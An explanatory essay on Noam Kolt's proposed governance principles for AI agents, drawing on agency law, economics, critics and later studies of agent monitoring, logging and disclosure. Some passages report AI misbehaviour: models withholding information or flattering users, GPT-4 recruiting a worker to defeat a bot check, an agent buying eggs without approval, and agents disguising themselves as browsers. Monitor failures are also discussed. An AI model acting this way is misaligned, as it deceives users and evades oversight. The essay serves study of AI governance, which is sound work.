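# Noam Kolt's three principles for governing AI agents: inclusivity, visibility and liability

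## What did Noam Kolt propose, and what did he build it on?

An AI agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. For example, it can book the flights for a trip, while a chatbot might only draft the itinerary. Economists and lawyers have long studied what goes wrong when people hand tasks to others. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) applies their work to AI agents and proposes three principles. Inclusivity means that AI agents should serve a wider set of interests and values than their user's alone, which is separate from whether the people they affect get a say in governing them. Visibility means that the design and operation of AI agents should be open to study, tracking and audit. Liability means that the people and firms behind an AI agent should be legally responsible for harm it causes.

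Kolt is an assistant professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in both the law faculty and the school of computer science and engineering. Kolt first posted the article on 15 April 2024 on SSRN, a website where legal scholars and economists share unpublished work, then posted a version on the preprint server arXiv on 14 January 2025 and revised it on 11 February. The *Notre Dame Law Review* published the final text in August 2026. The technology advanced in the meantime. Kolt wrote in an early abstract, which the consumer group Public Citizen reprinted in *Kolt paper on AI agents, something consumers might use*, that companies "are now building" agents that can navigate the internet, and changed this to "have now built" in the 2025 abstract. Many of the technical examples in the published text still date from 2023 to 2025, including the remark that no AI agent can yet arrange a whole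 overseas holiday by itself.

### Two theories of acting through someone else

Economists call the one who hands over a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent's conduct departs from the principal's goals and the principal cannot fully observe or control it. The classic treatment is Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 paper *Theory of the Firm*. In their example, a manager who owns an entire company pays the full price of a grander office. If she sells 40 percent of the shares, each dollar spent on the office costs her only 60 cents and the new shareholders 40, so she has reason to spend more than they would like. The shareholders can pay for audits and she can bind herself with guarantees, but some overspending will probably remain. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on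 monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances, and the remaining loss. Kolt uses the term more simply, to mean the losses from the agent's departure from the principal's goals plus the cost of directing and monitoring the agent. A principal cannot eliminate these costs, because checking every step would remove most of the benefit of delegating.

Agency law is a separate and narrower body of thought, made up of common-law rules. The authoritative summary for the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. Under § 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent that another, the agent, shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees. The agent is a fiduciary, meaning that he must act for the principal's benefit. Economists use the word "agent"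 much more broadly. Their textbook examples include company directors acting for shareholders, a relationship that the Restatement does not classify as true agency.

Kolt draws on economics to describe the structure of the problem, which is much the same whether the agent is an employee, a broker or a program, and on agency law for principles to handle it. He describes his article as the first attempt to combine the two for AI agents. The closest earlier work was a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield. It compared the difficulty of writing a contract that covers every contingency with alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably and safely pursues the goals intended for it, but it did not discuss agency law.

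Kolt uses these tools to identify four problems. One is information asymmetry, where the agent knows things about its abilities or actions that the principal does not. Another is loyalty, the agent's duty to act for the principal's benefit. The other two are authority and delegation, which Kolt illustrates with an example that runs through the article.

### Authority: what may the agent do with $100,000?

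Kolt uses an example in which a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed this task in 2023 as a new test of machine intelligence. The user sets a clear target but leaves nearly everything else open, including which platform the agent should use, what it may sell, which customers it may approach, how it may advertise and how often it should report back.

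Human agents often receive instructions like this, and agency law has rules for them. An agent must obey the principal's lawful instructions and stay within the authority she has granted, which also covers acts necessary or incidental to her objectives. If her instructions are incomplete, the agent must reasonably infer what she wants. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells her agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. A courier charges $95 and the post office $75. If the post office has recently been unreliable, the agent may reasonably choose the courier, even though the principal never mentioned reliability. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the authority and may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

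By the same reasoning, the agent with $100,000 can presumably buy stock and pay for advertising, since hardly anyone could run a shop without doing so. It has no authority to post fraudulent reviews, because a principal cannot authorise a crime. The hard cases fall in between, such as a legal but aggressive sales campaign aimed at people in debt. The user might be delighted with the profit or appalled by the method, and the agent cannot tell which from her instruction.

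Kolt accepts that a simple rule against illegal conduct would help, but he expects AI agents will need subtler rules of interpretation as well. He suggests using the duty of loyalty as a guide, so that an agent resolves doubts in favour of the principal's interests. He also suggests an approach from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues, who have proposed building "humble" machines that are uncertain about what their principals want. In a 2016 paper they modelled a person and a robot as players in a cooperative game. Both earn the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it, so the robot has to learn this from what the person does.

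Such a machine has a reason to ask questions because it is uncertain about what its user wants. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that its user would approve a large order of stock, and that a wrong guess would cost her $5,000. The expected cost of going ahead without asking is $500, so asking is worthwhile whenever the interruption costs her less than that. An agent that is certain of its goal will never ask, even when it is wrong. Agency law similarly requires human agents to seek clarification sometimes. In both settings, however, answering questions takes time, and a user who must approve every listing has not delegated very much.

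### Delegation: may the agent hire help?

An AI agent running a shop might create one program to find suppliers, another to write advertisements and a third to answer customers. AutoGPT, an early and unreliable AI agent from 2023, could already create other agents to help it. An AI agent might also recruit people. In tests of the language model GPT-4, researchers used it to recruit a worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

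The law calls such a helper a subagent, which § 3.15 of the Restatement defines as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent has agreed to perform for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Agents generally may not appoint subagents, but Kolt sets out two exceptions. An agent may do so if the principal's words or actions give it reasonable grounds to believe that she consents. It may also do so in an emergency, when it cannot reach the principal and must act to protect her interests.

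The user in the example said nothing about subagents. The emergency exception would rarely apply, because a program can message its user at any hour, so whether the agent may appoint subagents would nearly always depend on the user's consent. The legal test for consent is awkward to apply here because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and Kolt notes that working out what an AI agent "believes" is difficult and controversial. He also asks whether a subagent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or to the human user as well, and what it should do when the interests of the two conflict. Each subagent is another possible point of failure, and stopping a harmful agent may mean finding and stopping its subagents too.

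Kolt thinks § 3.15 could perhaps be adapted to AI agents, though he does not expect conventional agency law to solve the whole problem. Adapting it would also raise a difficulty that he does not spell out. The rule protects a human principal largely because she can hold the agent responsible for the people it appoints. An AI agent has no money or legal standing, so some person or firm would have to bear this responsibility, and § 3.15 does not identify one.

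### From the problems to the principles

Kolt argues that AI agents raise problems lawyers and economists already know from human agents, but that the usual remedies work poorly for AI. Bonuses and fines have little effect on a program that money doesn't motivate, and human supervisors cannot keep up with software that acts faster than they can read. He therefore concludes that AI agents need their own governance principles, along with new technical and legal infrastructure to put those principles into practice.

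Kolt provides no table matching problems to principles, so any such matching is a reconstruction. Loyalty leads fairly naturally to inclusivity, because Kolt reaches that principle by asking to whom an AI agent should be loyal. Information asymmetry leads to visibility. Liability responds mainly to the weakness of penalties against the agent itself, which is a failed remedy rather than one of the four problems. Authority and delegation have no principle of their own. In the final part of the article, Kolt returns to authority only to discuss when someone should be liable, and he does not take up subagents again. The article explains well why it is hard to decide whether the shopkeeping agent may run the aggressive campaign, or hire help to run it, but offers only a few suggestions for resolving the difficulty.

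### Can a program be an agent in law?

An obvious objection is that, according to comment e to § 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. Programs are "instrumentalities", or tools, of the people who use them.

Kolt agrees that this is the apparent consensus, but he uses the common law of agency as an "analytic lens", a source of structures, principles and vocabulary, and does not examine how it applies directly to AI agents. In a footnote, he also questions how firm the rule is. The drafters wrote that programs are instrumentalities "at present", which leaves room for change, and they supported the position with a single article from 2000, leaving out scholars who disagreed. As a possible compromise, he suggests treating agency as a continuum, so that the case for applying agency law grows with the autonomy of the system. He also quotes the legal scholar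 Simon Chesterman, who takes nearly the opposite view. Chesterman argues that because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority, agency law stops being useful just where AI becomes most autonomous and opaque.

The disclaimer rebuts the charge that Kolt has misread the law, but it does not establish how far the comparison holds, and he sometimes relies on that comparison a good deal. When discussing liability, for example, he proposes that lawmakers could create a rule for AI agents comparable to one in the Restatement, so he is borrowing much more than vocabulary.

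Eliza Mik raised a related point in *AI Agents: Tools or … Actors?* (2025), a review for the online law journal Jotwell. She called the article a "must-read" and admired its method, because she thinks scholars should test existing frameworks before they create new ones. But she was wary of discussing the loyalty of software when the real fault may be a sloppy prompt or bad programming. Her main question was about the distinction Kolt relies on when he writes that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors". She asked when a tool becomes an actor and whether autonomy is a matter of degree.

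Kolt's definition of an AI agent depends on "limited human involvement", but he doesn't clearly say how limited it must be. AutoGPT asked for its user's consent before certain actions, and its developers planned to relax that requirement over time, so the same product could gradually come to meet the definition. This matters less for the four problems, which can grow more serious as autonomy increases, than for the principles, because a legislator who wanted to require audits of AI agents would have to specify which programs count.

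*AI Agents are not ready* identifies a different problem with the analogy: agency law presupposes two parties, a principal and an agent, while model trainers, hosting companies, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Christina Lee writes in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that many scholars find agency law an intuitive framework for AI agents, while many others are sceptical.

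### The reply from software engineering

The most detailed criticism comes from Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist there. Kolt thanks Desai, among others, for comments on his article. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) agree with Kolt that agency law should not apply directly to software. They treat it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering that avoids those harms and meets those goals. They argue that ordinary software architecture already handles several of the problems that agency law is meant to address, arguably better than legal rules control a human agent.

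Their argument relies on application programming interfaces, or APIs, the fixed forms in which one program accepts requests from another. A language model on its own only produces text. To buy something, it must produce a request in the form a shop's API accepts. Other software forwards the request, the shop's system contacts the bank, and the bank approves or declines the payment, so each of these systems can reject the request.

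Desai and Riedl imagine a historian, Marla, who asks an AI agent to get sources on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have driven up the price of a rare book, and the cheapest copy costs $24 million, a figure taken from a real Amazon listing in 2011. The agent tries to buy it. Marla's credit limit is far lower, so the bank declines the payment and the agent reports the failure. For smaller mistakes, she has purchase alerts and chargebacks, which let a cardholder contest a payment afterwards. The bank's software blocks any payment over the limit, whereas a human agent can ignore a spending limit and face the consequences later. The seller benefits too, since checking a buyer's card is more reliable than trusting a stranger who claims to represent someone else.

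This is a strong answer to fears of runaway spending, but it is weaker on small errors and questions of judgement. Desai and Riedl cite a *Washington Post* reporter whose AI agent, OpenAI's Operator, bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without consulting him, although it was supposed to ask before significant actions. No credit limit would catch that, and the reporter learned of it from a card notification. A limit would also settle little in Kolt's example, because the user has already approved the $100,000 and the uncertainty is about how the agent may spend it. Some AI agents also face fewer barriers than the one in Marla's story. OpenClaw, which had two million weekly users in early 2026, can run any command that its user could type on their computer, and Desai and Riedl acknowledge that this gets around barriers that depend on which APIs an agent knows about.

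They have two complaints about Kolt in particular. One is that he concentrates on harm to principals and neglects the outsiders with whom agents make contracts. Agency law has detailed rules for these outsiders. For instance, an agent who conceals that she is acting for someone else becomes a party to the contract herself, which gives her a reason to disclose the relationship. The complaint is fair about contracts, since all four of Kolt's problems concern a principal and the agents who work for her. But harm to third parties is a central concern in his discussion of inclusivity and liability.

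The other complaint is that inclusivity, visibility and liability are broad notions that either overlook existing technical solutions or give engineers nothing specific to build. This applies more to inclusivity, where Kolt raises a series of questions he says he does not claim to answer, than to visibility, where he cites concrete proposals for activity logs and for identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved. Yet Desai and Riedl do not think existing engineering is enough either. Nothing in a payment system prevents an AI agent from favouring a seller who pays its developer a commission, and they want developers to train AI agents in something like the duty of loyalty.

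## Whose interests should an AI agent serve?

Kolt arrives at inclusivity through the duty of loyalty. Section 8.01 of the Restatement applies this duty to everything connected with the agency relationship, and the next four sections list what it forbids. An agent may not take a material benefit from a deal he makes for the principal (§ 8.02), act for the other side (§ 8.03), compete with her (§ 8.04), or use her property or confidential information for himself or a third party (§ 8.05). In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal sends her agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He buys them for $9,000, bills her $10,000 and keeps the difference. He has breached the duty even though she got the widgets at the price she named.

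### Why users need loyal agents

An AI agent can't keep the $1,000 for itself, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But the companies that build them do have interests. An agent might use information from its user to write personalised marketing, or to train new models that she never asked for. Kolt gives two reasons why users need something like the duty of loyalty.

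First, users may not know that a conflict of interest exists. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. She pays $25 more than she needed to, but may well be pleased because she never saw the lower offer. A company that deploys an agent could easily arrange this, since it can add its own instructions to the user's without showing them to her. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked the instructions of platforms and developers above those of users. A duty of loyalty would require the conflict to be disclosed before it harmed the user.

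Kolt's other reason for a general duty of loyalty is that instructions cannot cover everything. Without the duty, a user would have to tell her agent not to favour sellers who pay commission, not to pass on her address, and so on for every contingency she could foresee. Kolt suggests supporting the duty with measures such as a presumption that an agent has been disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user. The duty gives engineers a clearer goal but not a method for achieving it, and Kolt admits that translating loyalty into software is, on some level, the alignment problem itself.

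### Why loyalty to one user is too narrow

Researchers have usually framed alignment as the task of getting one AI agent to pursue one person's goals reliably, which is called single-single alignment. Kolt argues that solving this problem, which nobody has fully done, would not be enough. The agent would reliably help a malicious user do harm. Even a well-meaning user's agent could create externalities, which are costs that fall on other people. Kolt's examples are an online business whose agent practises unfair price discrimination or buys products that do egregious environmental damage. Suppose that stock from a polluting factory is $10 an item cheaper than the alternative, but the pollution costs the factory's neighbours $30 an item. An agent that serves only the business's owner will still buy it. Different users also have conflicting goals, so a company whose agents serve millions of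 people cannot satisfy all of them.

These problems call for different remedies. Agency law already deals with much of the misuse, because an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. Conflicts between users require a rule for settling them. Externalities require the agent, or someone else, to protect third parties even when this goes against the user's interests, which is the largest departure from ordinary loyalty.

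For support, Kolt turns to cases in which one agent serves several people. Economists say principals have heterogeneous preferences when they want different things, as a company's shareholders may. Under § 3.16 of the Restatement, two or more people can appoint the same agent as coprincipals for the same matter, as when two sisters sell an inherited house through one broker. Trust law can require a trustee to treat several beneficiaries impartially, so he may not invest to benefit the one who receives the income now while neglecting the one who will inherit the capital.

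The precedents fit users with conflicting interests better than injured strangers. Coprincipals choose their agent, and the person who sets up a trust decides who will benefit from it, but the factory's neighbours didn't appoint anyone and aren't named in any document. Kolt mentions a closer match in a footnote. Some fiduciaries, such as the trustees of a charity, must pursue an abstract purpose instead of the interests of particular people, though someone still has to decide on that purpose.

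### Two agents from one company

Kolt gives the example of a customer who uses an AI agent to negotiate the price of a product that another AI agent is selling, when the same company developed and operates both agents. He does not work through the example, so the numbers here are invented. If the buyer would pay up to $500 and the seller would accept $400 or more, then at a price *p* the buyer gains 500 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 400.

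The buyer's agent, if loyal, should push the price towards $400 and keep her $500 limit secret, while the seller's agent should push towards $500 and conceal his minimum. Both can be loyal at once, as two lawyers on opposite sides can. But the company behind both agents may know both limits. If it takes a 5 percent commission, it earns $24 on a sale at $480 and only $21 at $420, so it has a reason to let the seller's agent learn the buyer's limit. To be loyal, it would have to keep each user's information from the other's agent and tell both users that it is acting for both. With only two principals, it could also ask for their consent, which is one way agency law handles such conflicts.

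What inclusivity would add is less clear. On a modest reading, each agent still bargains for its own user, within limits that protect everyone else. Neither would deceive the other side, help a group of sellers fix prices, or complete a sale that seriously harmed outsiders. On a more ambitious reading, each agent would give equal weight to the buyer and the seller. At a price of *p* dollars, their combined gain is (500 − *p*) + (*p* − 400), or $100 whatever the price. An agent that aimed for the largest total would therefore have no reason to prefer $410 to $490. It would need a further rule of fairness, such as splitting the difference at $450. If both agents followed that rule, they would have nothing left to negotiate, and a buyer who might have paid $420 would pay $30 more because her own agent followed it.

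Kolt does not choose between these readings. He writes that agents should promote "a more diverse and pluralistic set of interests and values", which suggests the ambitious one. But addressing the dangers he lists for policymakers in this case, including collusion and other negative externalities, requires only the modest one.

### Does inclusivity undo loyalty?

Kolt observes that AI agents lack the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents. He later says that developers should not make "single-minded loyalty" their goal. His introduction softens the contrast by calling for agents that are loyal both to their users and to a broader set of interests. Still, a duty to act for one person's benefit is much weaker if the agent may weigh that benefit against everyone else's.

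In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries for their users, warning that a "fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties teeters on the edge of contradiction". Kolt quotes the line in a footnote but does not answer it. He notes that the usual legal solution is to obtain every principal's consent, but concedes that this would be "highly impractical if not impossible" for a popular system with thousands or millions of principals. Even if every principal consented, that would not help the factory's neighbours, who are not principals.

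Riedl and Desai show how a well-intentioned agent could run into the same problem. A user asks for a phonograph for under $500, and two sellers offer identical ones. The agent buys the more expensive one because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches the values its developer trained into it. Riedl and Desai count this as a failure of loyalty, because they think agents should serve the user except where that would break the law. A defender of inclusivity could rightly reply that sparing animals is a better reason for spending her money than earning a commission, but she still pays more without knowing it. The agent could avoid most of the problem by showing her both offers and letting her choose. Disclosure works less well for the polluting factory, because the shopkeeper might choose the cheaper stock.

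Mik raised a different objection in her review for Jotwell: values are hard to define and to capture in code. Even if they were easy to encode, she asked, should they be the values of the developer, the user, the shareholders or the consumers? A system told to increase shareholder value might charge vulnerable consumers more. The objection about code is somewhat weaker now that developers write many of their models' principles in ordinary prose. But prose can be vague, and it is still just as hard to decide whose values to use.

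Kolt does not say whose interests an AI agent should serve or how to weigh them against each other. He asks how to measure a user's interests when they are inconsistent or change over time, whether the companies that pay for AI agents may expect some service in return, and whether agents should advance an abstract set of values instead of anyone's interests. He mentions that on a large enough platform, serving all the users might amount to serving the public. That would do little for people who are harmed by the product without using it, and Kolt notes that Khan and Pozen dispute a similar argument about social media.

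### Loyalty within limits

Kolt has since co-written two papers that suggest ways forward. The earlier one, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025), opposes agents that large online platforms control and run for their own profit. It calls instead for "agent advocates", which users would control and which would act only in users' interests. The paper distinguishes a representative who acts for one side, such as a lawyer, from a go-between who moves between the sides, such as a matchmaker. A platform that stands between buyer and seller can exploit both. If each had a separate representative, the platform would have less opportunity to do so, and the leak in the negotiation example would be less likely.

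Exclusive loyalty to the user is hard to reconcile with Kolt's statement that single-minded loyalty should not be the goal. The two positions are compatible only if protecting other people is mostly someone else's job. Kapoor and colleagues propose digital clearinghouses, independent services through which agents' transactions would pass, to guard against collusion and fraud and to reduce externalities. This resembles a court, where each lawyer represents one client and the judge and the rules protect everyone else. The division of labour is coherent, but it makes inclusivity the responsibility of institutions that someone would have to build, rather than one of the agent's own goals. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that agent advocates would not solve misuse, might even embolden malicious users, and would not address the wider harms that arise when many agents interact.

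In the later paper, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) look to the law for limits on loyalty. They set out a field they call legal alignment, which studies how to design AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. For instance, an agent marketing a product would avoid fraudulent claims even if fraud law didn't technically apply to it. It could also borrow legal structures such as the fiduciary duty of loyalty, under which it would serve its user's best interests while avoiding wrongdoing.

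Law is an attractive guide here because legislatures and courts already balance the interests of people who disagree, and in a democracy they do so through public procedures that people can contest. For example, environmental law already sets limits on pollution, so a developer would not need to decide from scratch how much a factory's neighbours should tolerate. By contrast, private companies write most alignment policies themselves, and Kolt and colleagues think the public has too little input.

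They describe legal alignment as only a "lower bound", since law is silent on many moral questions and sometimes unjust. Kolt's own examples of harm, unfair price discrimination and serious environmental damage, are sometimes legal, so an agent could obey every law and still cause the harms that inclusivity was meant to prevent. The paper also maintains that a well-aligned system would refuse to follow laws that support genocide or slavery, which means that its designers need some standard besides the law. Designers must also decide which country's law applies when the developer, the user and the people affected live in different places, and that choice affects whose interests count.

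In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec instructed models to comply with applicable laws, as Kolt and colleagues note. It also limited them with principles that OpenAI had written itself. This approach is closer to the modest reading of inclusivity than to the ambitious one, because the model starts from someone's request and other people's interests mainly limit how it may help. Unlike a legislature, OpenAI can write its principles without asking the people they are supposed to protect.

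### Serving people and giving them a say

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, made that complaint central to its own definition of inclusivity. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* names the same three principles for AI agents as Kolt, although its passage on them does not cite his article. It describes visibility and liability in broadly similar terms, but defines inclusivity as giving "all affected communities a meaningful say", including workers, civil-society groups and governments in the Global South. These communities would help decide what data agents record, who can consult it and when agents may operate. The report mentions two possible mechanisms: oversight boards, and data trusts in which people help manage data.

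Kolt's principle concerns the interests an agent serves, while ITU's concerns who makes the decisions. Either can exist without the other. A trustee must be fair to all the beneficiaries, but they do not vote on the investments. A developer could likewise train an agent to avoid the polluting factory without consulting the neighbours. Conversely, the neighbours could have two seats on a board of nine and lose every vote. Young children, animals and future generations cannot take part in such a board, but an agent could still consider their interests.

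The two principles also need different tests. An auditor would test Kolt's by checking whether agents' actions impose unjustified burdens on other people, and ITU's by checking who took part in the decisions and whether they could change the result. A good result on one test is weak evidence about the other.

Giving affected communities a say can still help with the problem Kolt leaves open, because it offers a way to decide whose values an agent should follow when nobody can prove which values are correct. Kolt cites a project that gathered public input on the principles for training a language model, and much of the case for legal alignment rests on the public's role in making law. Participation raises a similar problem, though, because someone must first decide which communities count as affected and how many votes each one gets.

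## What should outsiders be able to see of an AI agent?

People need some way of seeing what an AI agent does to tell whether it is loyal to its user or fair to anyone else. Kolt therefore treats visibility as a condition for inclusivity. Policymakers can deal with problems such as collusion between agents only if they know how companies build and run those agents. Visibility also responds to information asymmetry, the gap between what an agent knows and what its principal knows.

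### What the user doesn't know

The asymmetry begins before any work is done, because a job candidate knows more about her own competence than the employer does. The employer may therefore hire the wrong person. Once she is hired, the employer can't easily tell how well she does the work, so she may put in less effort. A user who wants an AI agent to run a shop is in a similar position to the employer. She can't easily know in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can manage stock, or tell from a profit at the end of the month whether the agent earned it honestly. Kolt adds that if a goal is hard to turn into a performance measure beforehand, it will probably be hard to assess afterwards too.

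Agency law requires agents to keep their principals informed. Under § 8.11 of the Restatement, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell his principal any facts he knows or should know, if they matter to his duties or he knows she would want them. He must also disclose his own breaches and, in a dispute with her, show that he told her enough.

Asking the same of AI agents seems reasonable, but Kolt doubts that anyone can say what an agent "knows" or "should know". Researchers also don't yet know whether agents report that knowledge accurately. They have found models that withhold information strategically or flatter their users, so Kolt rejects some legal scholars' earlier comparison of programs to calculators, which would make honesty irrelevant. Users therefore can't rely on an agent's own account, and somebody has to check it.

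### Why ordinary monitoring fails

Monitoring is imperfect even when the agent is a person. A client hires an engineer because she lacks his expertise, and for the same reason she cannot judge whether he met the safety standards. Kolt expects AI agents to make monitoring harder. They can work at a speed and scale that no supervisor can match, and they may act in ways nobody predicted. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day, a person who spent one minute on each would need about 167 hours to check one day's work. Many of the actions would also be hard to judge, since a business decision can be sensible and still lose money.

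Kolt also cites a paradox that the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identified. Companies build these systems to outperform people, then rely on people to catch their mistakes. The more an agent outperforms its supervisor, the weaker her approval is as evidence that it did the work well.

He sees more promise in using AI agents to monitor other AI agents. If 10 of the 10,000 daily actions were harmful, a monitor that caught 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones would raise about 109 alerts, 9 of them real, and miss one harmful action. A person could review the alerts in under two hours, far less time than reviewing all 10,000 actions would take, but she would still have to recognise the nine real ones. Kolt also worries that monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and that people who trust them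 may delegate more, so that each failure does more damage. He adds that monitoring only finds problems, and someone else has to prevent or punish them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Two kinds of black box

Kolt argues that visibility helps people find present and future problems, intervene before harm occurs or spreads, and judge whether a remedy works. For example, if a regulator required shop agents to ask before spending more than $5,000, records from before and after the change would show whether costly mistakes had become rarer.

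In some respects an AI agent is easier to inspect than an employee. It can record its activity automatically, and its developers know its architecture and training data. Researchers can run experiments that would be impossible with people, such as building deceptive agents to test safeguards against them. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, though Kolt warns that this text may not match how the model reached its decision.

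Kolt describes current AI agents as black boxes in two senses. Technically, researchers understand little of what happens inside the language models that agents run on. Institutionally, people outside the leading companies know little about how those companies design and test their agents. A company could end the institutional secrecy at any time by publishing its test results, but openness alone would not explain how the model works.

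Kolt writes that attempts to reverse-engineer language models focus mainly on "toy models", which are much smaller than commercial ones. That is now out of date. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are proving tractable and form the basis of monitors the company runs in production. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It has also shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

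In her review for Jotwell, Mik went further than Kolt and called the technical problem seemingly unsolvable. She argued that people can understand how language models work in general but cannot determine the reasoning behind a particular output. Anthropic's change of course supports her view of complete explanations, but it supports her less on partial ones, since a tool that reads some of a model's internal activity may catch bad behaviour without explaining every decision. Much of what Kolt recommends doesn't depend on seeing inside the model. For example, a record that an agent paid a supplier $8,000 is useful even if nobody can explain the calculations that led to the payment.

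### Following one purchase

Kolt takes several of his tools from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote. The paper examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. To see how they differ, suppose the agent running the shop orders 400 desk lamps from a wholesaler at $20 each, a total of $8,000.

The deployer, the company that makes the agent available to the user, could attach an agent identifier to the order. At a minimum, the wholesaler would learn that the buyer is an AI agent. A more specific identifier would point to this particular agent and to an "agent card", which might name the deployer and the user, set out what the agent may do, and give the results of safety tests. The bank could see the identifier too, and either firm could refuse an order without one. The wholesaler still wouldn't see rival quotes or, unless the card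 included it, the user's plan to make $1 million. The shop's customers would learn nothing from an identifier on the wholesale order.

The deployer would do most of the real-time monitoring, since it can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. Its software might hold any order above $5,000 until the user approves it, as banks do with suspicious payments. The bank could also run checks, but only on the payment. Neither would have to store what it checked, which would help businesses with secrets to protect. Chan and colleagues expect this kind of monitoring to work best for clear rules, such as spending caps. It would not show whether 400 lamps was a sensible number. Collusion would also be hard to spot, because one shop's prices may seem normal until someone compares them with its rivals' prices, and rival shops may use agents from different deployers.

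Activity logs help people investigate problems afterwards. Suppose the lamps turn out to be counterfeit six months later. The wholesaler's log contains the order and the payment. The deployer's log could also contain the user's instructions, the suppliers the agent considered, the pages it opened and the reasoning it wrote out. An investigator could use the identifier to match the two logs, and might find that the agent had opened a warning about counterfeits before it ordered. If the agent had passed the order to a subagent, she would need that program's log too. She still might not learn why the purchase went ahead, since the written reasoning may be misleading. She would learn much less if the deployer had kept no log, and some cloud providers promise certain customers that they won't keep one.

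Some problems are too subtle to show up in any single purchase, such as a model slightly favouring wholesalers who pay its developer a commission. Kolt also supports a proposal to give outside auditors more access to the underlying language models, including their code and training data. An auditor could run thousands of test purchases to look for the bias, then search the training data for its source. The public would not see the code or training data, so it would have to trust the auditor.

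### Privacy, power and the trouble with identity

A full record of an agent that does someone's shopping, banking and correspondence is also a nearly full record of that person. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such records for unjustified surveillance. They propose limiting data collection according to the risk and giving each party only the detail it needs. A regulator studying lamp prices might receive totals without names, while the investigator of the counterfeits would have to show a compelling need for the full record.

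Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August 2026 workshop that works like a car's number plate. The wholesaler would see an identifier that means little by itself, and a third-party registry would record which person or firm it belongs to. A neutral party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through a legal process after harm had occurred. This would protect the user's privacy from wholesalers, but everyone would depend on the security of whoever held the data.

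Identifiers could also concentrate power. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to choose among those companies, even if their agents worked badly in the user's language or their logging was invasive. But if people are free to run agents on their own computers, no deployer attaches an identifier or keeps a log. Cloud companies could partly make up for this by checking large deployments, but a few companies dominate the market, so they would be watching much of society. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and free, open-source tools for issuing identifiers. They present a range of options and do not call for immediate adoption. Kolt is less cautious in his own article, where he calls visibility a priority for developers and regulators but does not weigh these drawbacks when discussing it.

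A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that even today a "single" agent is often a collection of instances running on several models. If the shop's agent made ten copies of itself and one of them ordered the lamps, an identifier shared by all ten would reveal the user but not which copy placed the order. Hadfield and colleagues want identity systems to track which agents descend from which, for agents that may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

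### How much companies disclose

Kolt has also helped to measure how much developers disclose about their agents. He co-led the first AI Agent Index, a public database with 33 fields of information on each of 67 agents as of the end of 2024. Casper, Bailey and colleagues compiled it from public information and correspondence with developers (*The AI Agent Index*, 2025). Developers had released documentation for 70 percent of the agents and code for almost half. But only 19.4 percent had a publicly disclosed formal safety policy, 7.5 percent had published results from internal safety evaluations, and 9 percent had reported external safety evaluations.

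*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the latest edition, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes 30 agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 fields for each. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. The two editions don't show a trend, because the second used different criteria and concentrated on fewer, more prominent products. Both measure disclosure rather than safety, so a blank field could mean that an agent was tested thoroughly but the results weren't published, or that it wasn't tested at all.

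The newer figures suggest that the lamp wholesaler would often be unable to tell what it was dealing with. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Only seven published stable technical details that a website could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because the company's Comet agent did not identify itself.

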